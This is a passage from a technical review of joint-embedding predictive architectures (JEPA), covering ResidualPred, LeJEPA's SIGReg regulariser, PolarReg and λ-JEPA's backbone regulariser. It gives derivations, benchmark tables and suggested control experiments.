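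But misalignment cannot be the only reason an EMA target is needed. DirectPred's predictor is aligned with the estimated correlation matrix by construction, yet it needed an EMA target in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Halvagal and colleagues. Their IsoLoss, which speeds up weak modes, did not need one.

### Starting the predictor near the identity

In the linear JEPA of De Melo Costa and colleagues, a mode grows away from zero only if its drive exceeds its decay, and a large initial predictor raises the decay more than the drive. Their method, ResidualPred, initializes the predictor at $W_p=I+\Delta W_p$ with $\Delta W_p\approx0$, so the arbitrary scale of a random initialization no longer determines which modes grow.

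I-JEPA's predictor is a transformer, which needs a further change. Its attention layers replace each token, here the embedding of one image patch, with a weighted average of all the tokens. With ordinary starting weights this average is nearly uniform and blurs the patches together. ResidualPred adds a constant, for example 10, to each token's score for itself:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+10\,I\right)V.$$

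Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the query, key and value matrices of attention. With 64 tokens and all other scores near zero, each token gives itself a weight of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+63)\approx0.997$.

The linear theory does not single out the identity, since a smaller multiple would let more modes escape. De Melo Costa and colleagues also say they extended the idea to attention by analogy and did not derive it.

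Still, the method improved I-JEPA on every image dataset they tried. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset | I-JEPA (%) | With ResidualPred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 40.9 |
| STL-10 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | 37.1 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, 30 epochs | 25.2 | 31.7 |

The ImageNet runs were short. The gain shrank when training lasted 90 epochs, and nobody has yet tested the method with I-JEPA's full recipe.

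On ImageNet, ResidualPred raised the effective rank from 107 to 189. Adding the regulariser SIGReg to I-JEPA instead gave nearly the same rank, 186, but only 29.2% accuracy. Higher rank therefore cannot account for all of ResidualPred's gain in accuracy.

As a control, De Melo Costa and colleagues froze ResidualPred's predictor at its starting value. The representation collapsed and the entire gain disappeared. The benefit therefore depends on how the predictor learns after initialisation, which the stability analysis near zero does not describe. They also estimated the drive in the image networks. The estimate did not distinguish the two predictors at initialisation, but after a few steps that trained only the predictor, it was higher with ResidualPred in all nine matched comparisons. This suggests that ResidualPred raises the drive, but it does not show that the higher drive produces the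 higher accuracy.

### A target distribution for the embeddings

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces stop-gradient and the EMA target with a penalty on how far the distribution of embeddings departs from an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction.

They argue that this is the safest choice when the later tasks are unknown. If two sets of embeddings have the same total variance but only one is isotropic, there is always some regression task on which the anisotropic set gives a regularised linear model more bias. Without regularisation, the total variance of the fitted coefficients is proportional to the sum of $1/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ are the variances of the embedding along its principal directions. The sum is 2 for variances of 1 and 1, but 5.6 for 1.8 and 0.2. For nearest-neighbour predictors, they prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimises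 the leading term of the average squared bias.

The variance argument is weaker than it looks. Unregularised least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the features, so noisier coefficients on small features need not make the predictions noisier. The linear bias argument concerns the worst possible task, and real tasks may be very different.

SIGReg enforces the target by projecting a batch of $n$ embeddings onto random unit vectors $a$. For each projection it computes the Epps–Pulley statistic,

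$$n\int\Big|\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^ne^{it\,a^\top z_j}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2w(t)\,dt,$$

where $w$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. The sum estimates the characteristic function of the projected embeddings, which for a standard Gaussian is $e^{-t^2/2}$. If every embedding were zero, the estimate would be 1 for every $t$ and the statistic would be large, so complete collapse is not a minimum. With a large vision transformer, LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet. A JEPA can evidently train well without stop-gradient or EMA, as VICReg can, but this leaves open whether the Gaussian target is the reason.

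Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to random subspaces of a 64-dimensional space and optimised them to minimise SIGReg. At the 5% level, the test accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32.

Using more random directions did not help. If total variance is correct, a collapsed batch has the right variance on average over directions, so the collapse is detectable only from differences between directions. When the variance is spread equally over $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the projected variance has a variance of $2(d-r)/(r(d+2))$ across directions. This is 0.010 for $r=48$ and $d=64$, barely above the sampling noise of about $2/256=0.008$. Adding directions changes neither value, but a larger batch reduces the noise.

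The weakness also appeared in training. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, $(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, another smooth count of dimensions computed from the covariance $\Sigma$. For 64-dimensional LeJEPA embeddings of a small version of ImageNet, it was 22.6 at epoch 40 and only 40.0 at epoch 200.

They also argue that LeJEPA's two loss terms conflict. One term pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which an embedding's length is independent of its direction. The other pulls views of the same image together. If all views of image $i$ have length $\rho_i$, this second term is proportional to $\sum_i\rho_i^2D_i$, where $D_i$ measures how much the views disagree in direction. Suppose two images have $D=0.1$ and $D=0.5$, and the available lengths are 7 and 9. The sum is 32.6 if the image with more disagreement gets the shorter length, and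 45.4 if it gets the longer one. The second term therefore favours short embeddings for ambiguous images. These images tend to lie in particular directions, between classes, so length becomes dependent on direction.

To test whether independence matters, Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties. One made the lengths follow the Gaussian's distribution, one spread the directions evenly over the sphere, and one made length and direction independent. The table gives average results over three runs on ImageNet-100.

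| Regulariser | Measured dependence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 86.8 | 78.9 |
| Length, direction and independence penalties | 18.7 | 80.0 |
| Length and direction penalties only | 114.7 | 81.0 |

Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly helped, but dropping the independence penalty helped more. Comparing the last two rows is informative because they differ in only one penalty and the measured dependence changed as intended. PolarReg, a refined version without the independence penalty, reached 75.5% on ImageNet after 100 epochs with a mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-B), compared with 72.1% for LeJEPA.

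These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. PolarReg still pushes directions to be uniform, and Das and Chaudhari proved that at its target every eigenvalue of the embeddings' second-moment matrix lies within $2/\sqrt d$ of 1. For $d=256$ that is within 0.125, so the covariance is nearly isotropic. The results are therefore evidence against requiring length and direction to be independent, but little evidence against requiring equal variance in every direction.

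### Protecting the backbone

LeJEPA and VICReg apply their regularisers to the projector's output, while later tasks use the backbone. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found in *λ-JEPA* that the backbone can have low rank even when the projector's output does not, because a nonlinear projector can create the missing dimensions. For example, if the backbone's output is $(X,0)$, with $X$ equally likely to be $-1$, 0 or 1, its covariance has rank one. A projector that outputs $(X,|X|)$ produces two uncorrelated coordinates with variances $2/3$ and $2/9$. In SimCLR, by contrast, Jing and colleagues had found that dimensions were missing from the projector's output. High rank at either layer therefore does not guarantee high rank at the other.

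A linear network suggests a remedy. Let $W_1$ be the backbone and $W_2$ the projector, and let the loss depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. By the same cancellation as in the balance relation, gradient flow without weight decay conserves

$$\Delta=W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top.$$

Suppose that $\Delta=-cI$ with $c>0$, which Demirel and colleagues call a negative layer balance. Then

$$W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2+cI.$$

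The first term on the right has no negative eigenvalues, so every singular value of $W_1$ is at least $\sqrt c$, even if the projector shrinks to zero. If the inputs have variance of at least $\kappa$ in every direction, the backbone's output has variance of at least $\kappa c$ in every direction. For a single mode, this is the earlier condition under which a sufficiently strong encoder can never reach zero. Both bounds require the backbone to have no more outputs than inputs.

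Weight decay at rate $\eta$ makes $\Delta$ decay to zero and so removes the protection. Demirel and colleagues restore it by adding $-\frac\gamma2\log\det(W_1W_1^\top)$ to the loss, which tends to infinity as any singular value of $W_1$ approaches zero. It adds $\gamma(W_1W_1^\top)^{-1}W_1$ to $\dot W_1$. Multiplying this by $W_1^\top$ leaves $\gamma I$, and its transpose contributes the same again, so

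$$\dot\Delta=-2\eta\Delta-2\gamma I,\qquad\Delta\to-\frac\gamma\eta I.$$

With $\gamma=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, the balance tends to $-2I$ and the singular values of $W_1$ eventually stay above about 1.4. This holds for any initialization in which $W_1$ has full rank. It guarantees that the backbone's output varies, but not that the variation is useful, because the backbone must also keep directions that contain only noise.

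For nonlinear networks, Demirel and colleagues apply the idea to the covariance of the embeddings. They average the embeddings of each image over its views, compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these averages in $d$ dimensions, and use

$$\mathrm{SACReg}=\tfrac12\big[\|\mu\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma-\log\det(\Sigma+\epsilon I)-d\big].$$

Without $\epsilon$, the penalty for losing a dimension would be infinite. In practice $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, and the penalty for a direction with no variance is about 4.1 before rescaling, so the regulariser discourages collapse but does not rule it out. λ-JEPA adds this regulariser, at both the backbone and the projector, to a loss that pulls views together.

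The table compares ViT-B networks after 100 epochs of training on ImageNet. Transfer is the average accuracy of linear classifiers on eight other image datasets. VISReg is a variant of LeJEPA. DINO and iBOT are established methods that train a network to match an EMA copy of itself.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| VISReg | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| DINO | 73.9 | 78.3 |
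| iBOT | 77.0 | 80.7 |
| λ-JEPA | 74.2 | 80.9 |

After 400 epochs λ-JEPA reached 76.0% and 82.0%. These methods differ in many ways, and λ-JEPA's ImageNet runs also used an EMA target, so the table does not isolate the effect of the backbone term. A more controlled experiment on ImageNet-100 added only that term to LeJEPA, VICReg, VISReg, SimCLR, DINO and BYOL. Backbone rank and classification accuracy rose for all six, though VICReg's linear-classifier accuracy improved less. The representations of an image's views did not become more alike, so greater invariance to augmentation does not explain the gains.

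This is good evidence that regularising the backbone helps, but the link to layer balance is weaker. In the linear theory, a strongly negative balance can push training towards the kernel regime. In two-layer ReLU networks, Demirel and colleagues found that stronger regularisation moved the NTK further from its starting value.

### Why a gain in accuracy is weak evidence

A method can work for reasons other than the theory that inspired it. Suppose a gain is 90% likely if the proposed mechanism is real, but 60% likely if it is not, because the change helps in some other way or the baseline was poorly tuned. Seeing the gain then multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by only 1.5. If the gain were only 10% likely without the mechanism, seeing it would multiply the odds by nine. Researchers also tend to publish the methods that worked, which makes a reported gain more likely whether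 or not the mechanism is real.

Baseline results also vary between papers. For a LeJEPA ViT-B trained for 100 epochs, Demirel and colleagues report 69.7% on ImageNet and Das and Chaudhari report 72.1%. This 2.4-point difference is about as large as DirectPred's gain over a trained linear predictor, so comparisons need the same code, evaluation and tuning effort for both methods.

The most useful controls change the proposed cause and leave the rest of the method alone. For DirectPred, one could keep the computed eigenvalues but rotate the eigenvectors away from those of $F$. If accuracy stayed high, eigenvector alignment would not be the reason the method works. For ResidualPred, one could rescale an ordinary predictor until its measured drive and decay matched those of ResidualPred. If the theory is right, most of the difference in accuracy should then disappear.

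Rank needs a different control, because SACReg may help by adding useful features or merely by spreading out the embeddings. One could raise the backbone's rank by the same amount with variation unrelated to image content. If accuracy rose as much as with SACReg, the extra features would not explain its benefit.
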